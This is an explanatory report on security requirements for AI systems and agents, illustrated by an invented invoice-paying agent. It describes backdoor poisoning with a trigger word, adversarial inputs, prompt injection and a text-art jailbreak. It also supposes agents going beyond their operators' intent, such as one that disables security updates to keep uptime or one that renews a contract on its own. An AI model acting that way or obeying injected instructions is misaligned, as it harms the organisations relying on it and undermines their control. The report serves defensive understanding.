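# Security requirements for AI systems: from protecting the model to limiting what an agent may do

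## What an AI agent is and how access control works

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is an outside function the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or making a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. The first security requirements for AI came before most of this use and focus on the model. They protect its training data and the numerical weights that training produces, and guard against inputs that could fool it. From 2025, guidance for agents also addressed which actions a system may take. Much of that guidance borrows from access control, the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Engineers developed its basic ideas decades ago for people and ordinary programs.

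US federal documents now often use "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI". President Trump told federal agencies to make this change in an executive order on 29 September 2026. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that some agencies still wrote "AI". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, uses "SI agent" for what this report calls an AI agent: typically at least one generative model, plus software that gives it tools for "discretionary actions".

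### The agent loop

The software that connects a model to its instructions, tools and execution environment is the harness. An agent works by passing text back and forth between the two. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It holds standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each accepts, and the user's request.
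2. The model reads the context and generates a response. This is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance the name of a command-line tool and the command to run.
3. The harness executes the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It requests the contents of two files, then an edit and a second test run, which passes. It then tells the user that the bug is gone. A larger job can chain dozens of calls, and Bolin says there may be hundreds before the user hears anything.

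The useful place for security controls in this cycle is between steps 2 and 3. The model only produces text. A request to pay a supplier, for example, is a few lines naming a tool, a payee and an amount, and no money moves until the harness runs it. Software outside the model can therefore inspect, change or refuse the request. In Anthropic's system, the model picks the tools, but the operator controls whether the calls execute. If a call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so blocking one call does not necessarily end the attempt.

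Step 4 also matters because instructions, requests and tool results all accumulate in the context. A supplier's email ends up in the same stream of text as the operator's rules. This allows indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them. When the limited context fills up, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, which may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation.

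A rule written into the context is therefore weaker than one that software enforces. Codex uses both. Its harness gives the model a written description of the sandbox, the restricted area in which commands run, and separately enforces that sandbox. This enforcement covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that users connect from outside servers must enforce their own limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, warns more generally that a harness does not guarantee isolation.

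### How agents differ from chatbots and conventional software

An AI agent without tools is a chatbot. Its output can be wrong or harmful, but a person has to act on it before anything else changes, for example by copying the code, sending the letter or making the transfer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies from four other countries co-wrote, makes a similar distinction between generative AI, which commonly makes content for people to use or act on, and agentic systems, which plan and act without continuous human intervention. A person may therefore review only some of an agent's actions before they take effect, or none of them.

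Conventional software also acts without a person at each step. A payroll program, for example, pays thousands of people overnight, but its developers fixed the steps in advance and a tester can read them. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission to NIST from the AI company Perplexity, points out that an agent builds its workflow as it goes, choosing tools and chaining actions based on intermediate results. This makes it useful for tasks nobody has fully specified, but it also makes it much harder to list beforehand what the system might do, or to prove that it will never take a particular action.

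OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent would handle the same invoice job. Partway through, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would stop invoice processing. An employee would recognise that renewing it is a new commitment and check with someone. Conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps with the invoices and try to pay for it.

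The employee is the more useful comparison, since many existing controls assume the user is one. Li and colleagues observe that desktop systems usually give their users enough access to do serious damage. Organisations tolerate this because most people act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the rest, and people work slowly. An agent works at machine speed and has no job or liberty to lose. The organisation that deployed it remains responsible, which gives the organisation a reason to take care but does not deter the agent.

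### Authentication, authorisation and audit

The following invented example is similar to OpenAI's but more detailed. A company runs an invoice agent that reads email from suppliers, matches each invoice to a purchase order in the company's database, and can pay up to $10,000 at a time through a payment interface. When an invoice for $6,200 arrives, the model requests a search for the purchase order. The harness runs the search and returns an order with the same supplier and amount. The model then requests a payment.

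The payment interface must now allow or refuse the payment. In the standard description, from the computer scientist Butler Lampson's *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), the interface is a "guard", a component that stands between the requester and the resource. The guard is separate from the resource so that the guard can stay simple. It relies on three mechanisms, which Lampson calls the gold standard because their names all begin with "Au", the chemical symbol for gold.

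*Authentication* establishes who is making a request. The request carries a credential, such as a secret key or a temporary token, that ties it to a principal. A principal is any person, program or agent that an access-control system can identify and grant permissions to. The Australian guidance recommends that developers build each agent as a separate principal with its own keys, and OpenAI's guide likewise warns against treating an agent's identity as an employee's. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, the payment interface could not distinguish the agent's requests from the clerk's.

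*Authorisation* settles what that principal may do. Lampson (2006), in *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, writes access rules as a principal, an operation and an object, and one of his examples happens to be an invoice: Jones may pay invoice 432 on account Q34. The invoice agent's rules in the same form would look like this:

| Principal | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read | Supplier mailbox |
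| Invoice agent | Search | Purchase-order database |
| Invoice agent | Pay up to $10,000 at a time | Supplier payments account |

Jones's rule applies to one specific invoice. The agent's rule covers any payment below the ceiling, because nobody knows yet which invoices will arrive next week.

*Audit* is the logging of each decision the guard makes, so that someone can later work out what the principal did and why the guard allowed it. Lampson argues that real-world security depends more on police than on locks, and that detecting an attack, recovering from it and punishing the culprit matter more than preventing it. With an agent, the log still helps people detect a bad payment and recover the money, but punishment no longer applies unless a person was behind the payment.

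The table lists the agent's permissions, meaning what the technical controls let it do. Task authority is what the person or organisation meant the agent to do in this task, and it is usually narrower. The company wants the agent to pay only invoices that match real orders for goods that arrived, but none of the three rules requires this. In OpenAI's renewal case, the payee and the amount may both be within the limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's guide states that a credential that lets an agent run "is not task authority", and that a connection to a tool is not permission to use everything the tool offers.

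This gap between permission and task authority causes less trouble with human staff, because employees know much about their jobs that isn't written into the access rules. The gap also tends to widen unnoticed. Lampson observes that people complain at once when too little access stops them working, but too much access goes undetected until an audit or an obvious attack.

Three further rules build on these mechanisms, and each has a long history outside AI:

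- Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them; the definition in NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry already extends to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits an agent well.
- Zero trust is an architecture in which the system authenticates and authorises every request and trusts none for where it comes from, even inside the company's own network.
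- Segregation of duties is the rule that no single principal can complete a sensitive process alone, so that whoever adds a supplier to the books, for example, cannot also pay that supplier.

### What counts as a security failure

Security engineers usually sort failures under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means controlling who can read information. Integrity, in Lampson's definition, covers both how information changes and how resources are used, so he classes the theft of money as a failure of integrity. Availability means that people can get information and services promptly when they need them.

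Li and colleagues apply confidentiality, integrity and availability to agents. An agent breaches confidentiality when it reads a customer's records for a good reason and then leaks them through a message or a shared file. It breaches integrity when it deletes the wrong files or sends money it should not. It also breaches integrity when it does the job badly under someone's influence, for example by buying from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less. Availability suffers when an agent gets stuck in a loop of retries, or when one failed step stalls every agent waiting on it.

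How broadly an organisation interprets "integrity" affects what it counts as an incident. Suppose the invoice agent pays a genuine supplier twice, but the database is intact, no secret has leaked and every system is running. On Lampson's definition this is still an integrity failure, because money went where the company did not want it to go. The US statutory definition of an incident refers to the integrity of information or of an information system, which fits a double payment awkwardly, though the statute also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA have a separate category for agents that break the operator's limits without instruction, and they list unauthorised financial transactions among the examples. They treat the AI system as the source of these incidents, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity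 incident.

### Two questions about the invoice agent

Model-centric requirements protect an agent's model, meaning its training data, weights, inputs or outputs. They guard against theft and corruption. For example, a thief might copy the weights, or someone might add training examples that make the model approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. A supplier might also alter a scanned invoice so that the model misreads the total.

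The question *What can it do if its model is wrong?* applies whether an attacker has tampered with the model or the model has misread a decimal point. Li and colleagues stress that all three kinds of failure can occur without an attacker, through model errors, faulty configuration, or a recovery routine that repeats an action already taken. Requirements that address this question are action-centric: they govern what the system is permitted to do, whatever the model decides. The $10,000 ceiling is one such requirement, provided that the payment interface enforces it and the company has not merely written it into the agent's instructions.

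Protecting a model does little to limit what an agent may do, and the reverse is also true. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still have an agent that pays the same invoice twice. It could also cap every payment and still lose the weights to a thief who never touches the payment interface. Protecting the model does make some wrong actions less likely, but it can't rule them out. OpenAI's guide calls for controls that hold even when the agent is "mistaken or misaligned", and it defines the blast radius as the harm still possible after all enforced controls.

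For the invoice agent, that figure is larger than the ceiling suggests, because the rule limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. If the model goes wrong one evening and requests forty payments of $9,500, the payment interface will authenticate the agent, find each amount within its permission, log the decision and pay out a total of $380,000.

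## Requirements that protect the model: data, weights and inputs

Between 2023 and 2025, governments and standards bodies wrote requirements to protect a model's training data, its weights and the inputs it receives in use.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023. They cover AI systems from design to maintenance and, according to CISA (2023), 23 cybersecurity organisations backed them. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands the parts on deployment and operation. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024; NIST SP 800-218A) adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025; NIST AI 100-2) classifies the attacks and describes the limits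 of known defences.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. The European standards body ETSI then adopted its provisions almost word for word in a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) is binding law, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An invoice agent would probably fall outside it. The article requires, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

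### Training data

In a poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish several kinds. Availability poisoning makes the model worse in general, while targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker has to get the trigger into the training data and later into an input. The second step is easy against an invoice agent, because suppliers write the invoices.

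Poisoning is older than language models. In 2006 researchers demonstrated it against software that generates signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. It is also a risk for agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists data poisoning and deliberately placed backdoors among the risks that come from the model inside an agent.

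In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an assumption common in earlier research, that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because the same percentage of a bigger dataset means more documents. The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more data.

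The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output (how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger.

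Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

Spot checks are unlikely to catch poisoned documents this rare. If the average document is a thousand tokens long, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 million documents. A reviewer who read a million of them at random would expect to find one poisoned document, and might well mistake it for a formatting error.

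The result doesn't show that 250 documents could make an agent approve payments. Making a model output gibberish is a crude effect, the largest model tested was small by current standards, and the main experiment stopped before the later training that makes a model a usable assistant. A backdoor for approving payments would have to survive that training and then produce a precise action.

ETSI warns in provision 5.2.4-2 that "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". Developers must therefore document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Under the next provision, the record "should" include the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. In ETSI's drafting, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. Leaving the date optional is a weakness, because a clean web page can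 later be poisoned.

Other clauses are meant to keep bad data out. NSA recommends a catalogue of trusted data sources and contract terms for third-party data. ETSI requires developers to check and clean data, and to do so again when they revise a model using feedback from users. If clerks' corrections are used to retrain the invoice model, for example, a supplier who can provoke corrections has some influence over its training. Booth and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of the integrity of training data. They also add that developers should confirm this integrity before using the data, a practice missing from NIST's general framework.

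Booth and colleagues give "attestations of the integrity and provenance of training datasets" as an example of evidence that a developer followed these practices. Such an attestation usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash. If the dataset's current hash matches the one the developer recorded, nobody has altered the dataset since then. But a dataset that was already poisoned when the developer recorded the hash will also pass this check.

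Provenance records are more useful after data has been poisoned. If someone reports that a website carried poisoned pages in a given month, a developer who recorded the addresses and dates of the collected pages can check whether the poisoned ones entered the training data. Testing helps less, because a backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the tester doesn't know. Still, ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, which may catch general damage.

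A company that rents its model can do little of this itself. NCSC says that users often lack the visibility or expertise to assess the systems they use, and it assigns responsibility to the providers of AI components. Later guidance focuses on the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that third-party datasets and pre-trained models can arrive already compromised, and Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* describes a joint NSA document on these supply chain risks.

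### Weights

The weights are a set of files, and whoever copies them has the model. NSA calls them "the essence of the AI system" because they contain the results of expensive computing, data collection and research. Someone with access to the files could also alter them. NCSC warns that an attacker who can only send queries may collect enough answers to reconstruct what the model does or to recover some of its training data.

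The clauses on weights vary widely in how much they ask. The UK government requires only "proportionate protections" where weights could be confidential, and ETSI repeats this. NSA is much more specific, probably because of its readers: NSA (2024) announced the guidance as support for owners of national security systems and for defence companies. It recommends:

- two-person control, under which nobody can reach the weights alone
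- encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys separately from the data
- storage in a vault or a highly restricted network zone
- interfaces that return only the minimum data each task needs

Booth and colleagues go further by recommending that developers permit only indirect access to weights, and suggest that they "consider preventing all human access". Developers could still run the model through a controlled service but could not open or copy the weight files. They also recommend storing weights separately from training data, so that one break-in doesn't expose both.

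Encryption protects stored files, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder may find them in memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the processor. Neither measure prevents extraction through queries. To counter that, ETSI suggests limiting how fast a customer can query the model.

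How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop an attacker with the corresponding resources:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
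| SL1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 professionals, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency, priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

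RAND's levels describe which attackers an organisation could withstand. The NSA lists measures, and an organisation could adopt all of them and still not know whether it would withstand a criminal group. RAND also gives example measures for each level, but the attackers' budgets make the levels comparable. The budgets are based on the assumption that attackers need skilled people for most of the work, so attackers who can use AI for it would get further with the same money.

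Evidence of compliance would include a list of everyone with access, logs of each access, records of when the security module released a key, and the results of hired testers' attempts to steal the weights. Testers can imitate an SL3 attacker fairly well, but nobody can hire a thousand state-level experts for several years to test SL5, so a claim to meet SL5 has to rest partly on argument.

ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share so that recipients can verify the components are authentic. Hashes can be used to detect tampering but not theft, because copying a file doesn't change it.

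These requirements do little for many users of agents. If a developer has published a model's weights, they are no longer secret, and Booth and colleagues limit confidentiality monitoring to closed models. A company that uses a model through a provider's service never holds the weights, and the NSA excludes such companies from its guidance. The provider's security still matters to them, because an attacker who has the weights can work out offline which inputs will fool the model.

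### Inputs

An evasion attack alters a model's input without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues trace early versions of these attacks to 1988, and describe attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on neural networks that classify images in 2013. Some evasion attacks work in the physical world. Researchers misled facial recognition with printed spectacle frames, and made a vision system misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

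The standard definition concerns small changes. Let *f* be a model that assigns labels, *x* an input whose correct label is *y*, and δ (delta) a change to that input. Then *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the definition allows. In a targeted attack, the model must also output a particular wrong label that the attacker chose. Researchers measure size in several ways:

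- ℓ₀ counts how many values changed.
- ℓ₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

With ℓ∞ and ε = 8/255, a common choice for images, each colour value may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change like this.

A simplified model shows why such a small change can be enough. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and approves an invoice if the total is positive. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Ignoring values already at the end of the scale, the total rises by

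150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

The attacker's changes all push the total in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with the number of values. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.012.

Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can compute the gradient, which shows how a slight change to each input value would affect the model's error. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change to the image back within the limit ε.

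Both methods need the weights. An attacker without them can estimate useful changes to an input by querying the model repeatedly, or build adversarial examples against a different model and hope they also work on the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that neural networks are vulnerable to these attacks too.

Robustness testing measures how often the model stays correct under attack. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly under *every* change of size ε or less. Checking every change is usually infeasible for a large network, so testers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly.

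Suppose a model labels 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and 520 of them remain correct under attack by projected gradient descent. Its ordinary accuracy is 94%, and its robust accuracy is at most 52%, because a better attack might break more. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them. They recommend testing with adaptive attacks, in which the tester knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

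Certification works from the other direction and proves that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given input. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote on the labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the vote cannot change for any ℓ₂ change smaller than

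*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. If such a proof holds for 300 of the 1,000 images and their labels are correct, robust accuracy for changes of that size is *at least* 30%.

More noise allows larger guarantees but usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, also tends to reduce accuracy. Formal verification avoids this loss but needs a lot of computation.

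The requirements for inputs are much less precise than these tests. ETSI says developers and operators must design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". NSA calls for thorough testing, including adversarial testing, after each modification of a model. It also recommends watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which may come from someone probing the model. NCSC suggests detecting adversarial inputs, including those that exploit image resizing. For example, an attacker could prepare an invoice scan that shows one total at full size and another after the harness shrinks it for the model.

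Neither Article 15(5) nor any of these documents sets a value for ε, names an attack to test against or gives a pass mark. A developer could therefore report "robustness testing" after trying one weak attack. Useful evidence would include how the size of the input change was measured, the value of ε, the attack used, whether it was adaptive, and the model's accuracy with and without the attack.

Even a good result covers only small numerical changes, which make sense for images but not for text, where changing one word of a contract can reverse its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that gets past a chatbot's safeguards by drawing a forbidden word in text characters. The drawing looks nothing like the typed word but means the same thing. Several of these documents also list prompt injection as an input attack, although ε doesn't limit it, since a planted instruction can be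 any length and fully legible. A false invoice for goods that never arrived needs no disguise, because a model may read it correctly and still request the payment.

### What the same documents required of actions

Several of these documents also restricted what a system could do, so "model-centric" describes individual requirements better than whole documents. In 2023 the NCSC already told developers to "apply appropriate restrictions to the possible actions" of AI components that change files or send output to other systems, with separate fail-safes if necessary. It also called for controls on what data an AI system can access.

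OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, was more explicit in its 2023 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list included an entry called "Excessive Agency", for systems that can take damaging actions when the model produces unexpected output. The entry applies whatever the cause of the malfunction, including an attack, a badly written prompt or poor model performance. This is very close to the definition of an action-centric requirement, and it predates most guidance for agents by about two years.

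OWASP traced the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email could make the assistant send spam from the user's account. To guard against this, the developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, give the assistant a read-only credential, or require the user to approve each message by pressing "send".

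UK government guidance included a similar rule in January 2025, and ETSI kept it as provision 5.1.2-6. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions on them must be "only provided as required for functionality" and subject to a risk assessment. This rule applies least privilege to the AI system itself. Elsewhere in the documents, least privilege is mostly a way to protect the model from people. NSA, for example, recommends it for access to the AI system, as does the draft entry in the control overlays that NIST (2026) is planning.

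ETSI's standard also recommends, but does not require, that designers include capabilities for human oversight. Technical measures to support oversight are mandatory only where the organisation relies on it to control a risk. An operator that doesn't rely on oversight can therefore meet the mandatory provisions without a person approving any action.

Action-centric requirements therefore existed early on, but they were few and general. ETSI (2025) counted 72 trackable items under 13 principles in the first version of its standard, published in April 2025. In the December version, only provision 5.1.2-6 directly limits the AI system's permissions on other systems. The invoice agent could comply with this provision and still make the forty payments of $9,500, because paying suppliers is its function.

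### What the documents left out, and what has changed since

The documents also differ in what they cover, and most have changed or led to further guidance since publication.

| Document | Outside its scope | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2023 | AI that doesn't use machine learning; tests for safety or fairness | The NSA and the UK government built on it |
| NSA, 2024 | Organisations using AI systems that others deploy | Further joint guidance on supply chains |
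| Booth and colleagues, 2024 | Deployment and operation; most data governance | President Trump revoked the order that commissioned it in January 2025; NIST still listed it a year later |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Failures from design flaws without an attacker | Corrected version in April 2025; further error noted in June |
| UK government, 2025 | Systems for research that nobody will deploy | Government plans to match the ETSI standard |
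| ETSI, December 2025 | Systems for research that nobody will deploy | Replaced the April 2025 specification |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5), 2024 | Systems not classed as high-risk | European Commission proposed a delay |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under ETSI's faster schedule, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt its standard and withdraw conflicting ones.

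The NIST taxonomy changes more often. The 2025 edition updated the January 2024 guidelines, and NIST said it had restructured the section on generative AI. In a presentation, Vassilev described the taxonomy as a standard that NIST maintains annually.

Booth and colleagues cover building a model and integrating it into other software, but not running the result. This exclusion matters most for agents, because an agent acts only when someone runs it. Booth and colleagues cite OWASP's "Excessive Agency" entry, but next to tasks about securing development tools and environments. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* do not specifically cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Developers now use this method widely to train models for agents.

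Suppose the invoice agent misreads a decimal point and pays $62,000 in seven instalments instead of $6,200 once. The error falls outside the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues because nobody attacked the agent, and outside the tasks set by Booth and colleagues because it happened in operation. In comments to NIST, Anthropic (2026) called the scope of each document reasonable on its own, but argued that NIST had limited them all to outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system.

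## Requirements that limit what an agent may do

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. Besides hostile data and deliberate backdoors, its request covered the risk that an uncompromised model may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's earlier documents had left this risk out. One of NIST's examples is specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of its goal in a way nobody wanted. The invoice agent that misreads a decimal point and pays $62,000 fits NIST's general description of the risk, although NIST's examples concern models with the wrong objective rather than simple mistakes.

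NIST also defined its subject by what agents do, asking for information on systems whose actions "affect external state", meaning they cause persistent changes outside the agent system itself. Examples include paying a supplier or deleting a customer's file, but not drafting a summary for a clerk to read. The request mostly excluded chatbots, general advice on generative AI, and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

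### From resisting attacks to permitting actions

The requirements of 2023 to 2025 mostly described attacks that a model should withstand. Some newer ones start from a list of allowed actions. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI. Its first pillar, "Purpose", defines the actions that a system or agent "is permitted to execute". In its reply to NIST, the consulting firm BCG described the same change, which *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises as a shift in the security question from what a model can generate to what a system may execute.

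Assessing AI systems by the actions they can take changes which ones count as risky. The OCC suggests classifying systems by their potential consequences, how much agency people have given them and how much human oversight they have, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could then be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. A model-centric assessment would probably rank them in the opposite order, since the advanced model is more valuable to a thief and harder to test.

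However, the OCC says only that controls "could" become more intense as the potential consequences grow, and examiners apply their own judgement. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a bad payment is an operational risk whether an agent or a clerk makes it.

### What respondents wanted from NIST

More than 930 organisations and individuals replied to NIST's request, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, counted over 80 substantive comments and listed the recurring positions. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and many others wanted NIST to add material on agents to documents that security teams already use, and opposed a parallel set of rules.

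In NIST's own summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report a similar consensus. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that worries about security are holding back adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting. *Agent Security RFI*, a reply from the Center for a New American Security, gives one reason why: traditional software executes predefined instructions, whereas an agent chooses its own actions, so an organisation has to trust its judgement as well as its execution.

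Many respondents also wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said this layer should be deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer. Two think tanks cited research in which adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and similar attacks more than 90% of the time. If a supplier's email leads the invoice agent's model to request a $50,000 payment, the payment interface will block it regardless of what the email said, because the amount is over $10,000.

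BSA, a trade group for software companies, argues however that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with rules, and that fixed policies work poorly when an agent keeps switching between tools, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both positions are reasonable. A fixed rule reliably stops the actions it describes, but someone has to describe them in advance, and a sequence of individually harmless actions may match no rule.

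Several companies therefore wanted a person to approve the most consequential actions. Docusign gave the example of a million-dollar contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices a year would make ten errors a year at 99.9% and one error every ten years at 99.999%.

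Many of the filings came from companies that sell identity systems, monitoring or cloud services, so they are not a neutral survey of expert opinion. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several of these companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity. Every other firm would have to build around whichever design NIST chose.

Trade groups also asked for voluntary guidance. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place". But Wallsten and Oh Lam expect even a voluntary NIST standard to become hard to avoid, because courts may use it to judge negligence, and insurers and government buyers may write it into their terms.

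### The six-agency guidance

The broadest government guidance on agents so far is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It covers agents built on large language models and is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. Like NIST's request, it covers both risks from an agent's own behaviour and attacks on the agent.

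The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its credentials. In the agencies' example, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** The system is insecure from the start. A customer-support agent, for instance, obtains its permissions at start-up and continues to rely on them after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
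- **Behaviour:** The agent acts in a way its developers did not foresee. If its goal is to maximise a system's uptime, it might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** Faults spread between connected agents and tools. One agent invents a fact and the next accepts it, or the agents keep replanning until they exhaust the system's resources.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can establish what caused an error, because several agents each made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented.

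The categories overlap. In the procurement example, the attacker enters through a third-party component, which is a structural risk, and can approve payments because the agent has too much access. The attack also takes longer to detect because the trusted agent's logged actions look like normal work.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider alternatives, including eliminating a low-value process. Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

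Taken literally, this advice rules out the invoice agent, which can spend a company's money overnight, unsupervised. Yet the agencies also give rules for high-impact actions, such as requiring human approval before an agent deletes critical records. Agents limited to low-risk work would rarely need such rules, so the agencies probably expected some organisations to give agents riskier work than they recommend. To follow the stricter advice, a company could let the agent match invoices and prepare payments, and have a clerk release the money.

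The agencies want organisations to handle agent security "within established cyber security frameworks" instead of as a separate discipline. This question dominated the replies to NIST, and most of them took the same view. The agencies reason that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT, so proven principles such as access management, continuous monitoring and layered defences should apply to them too.

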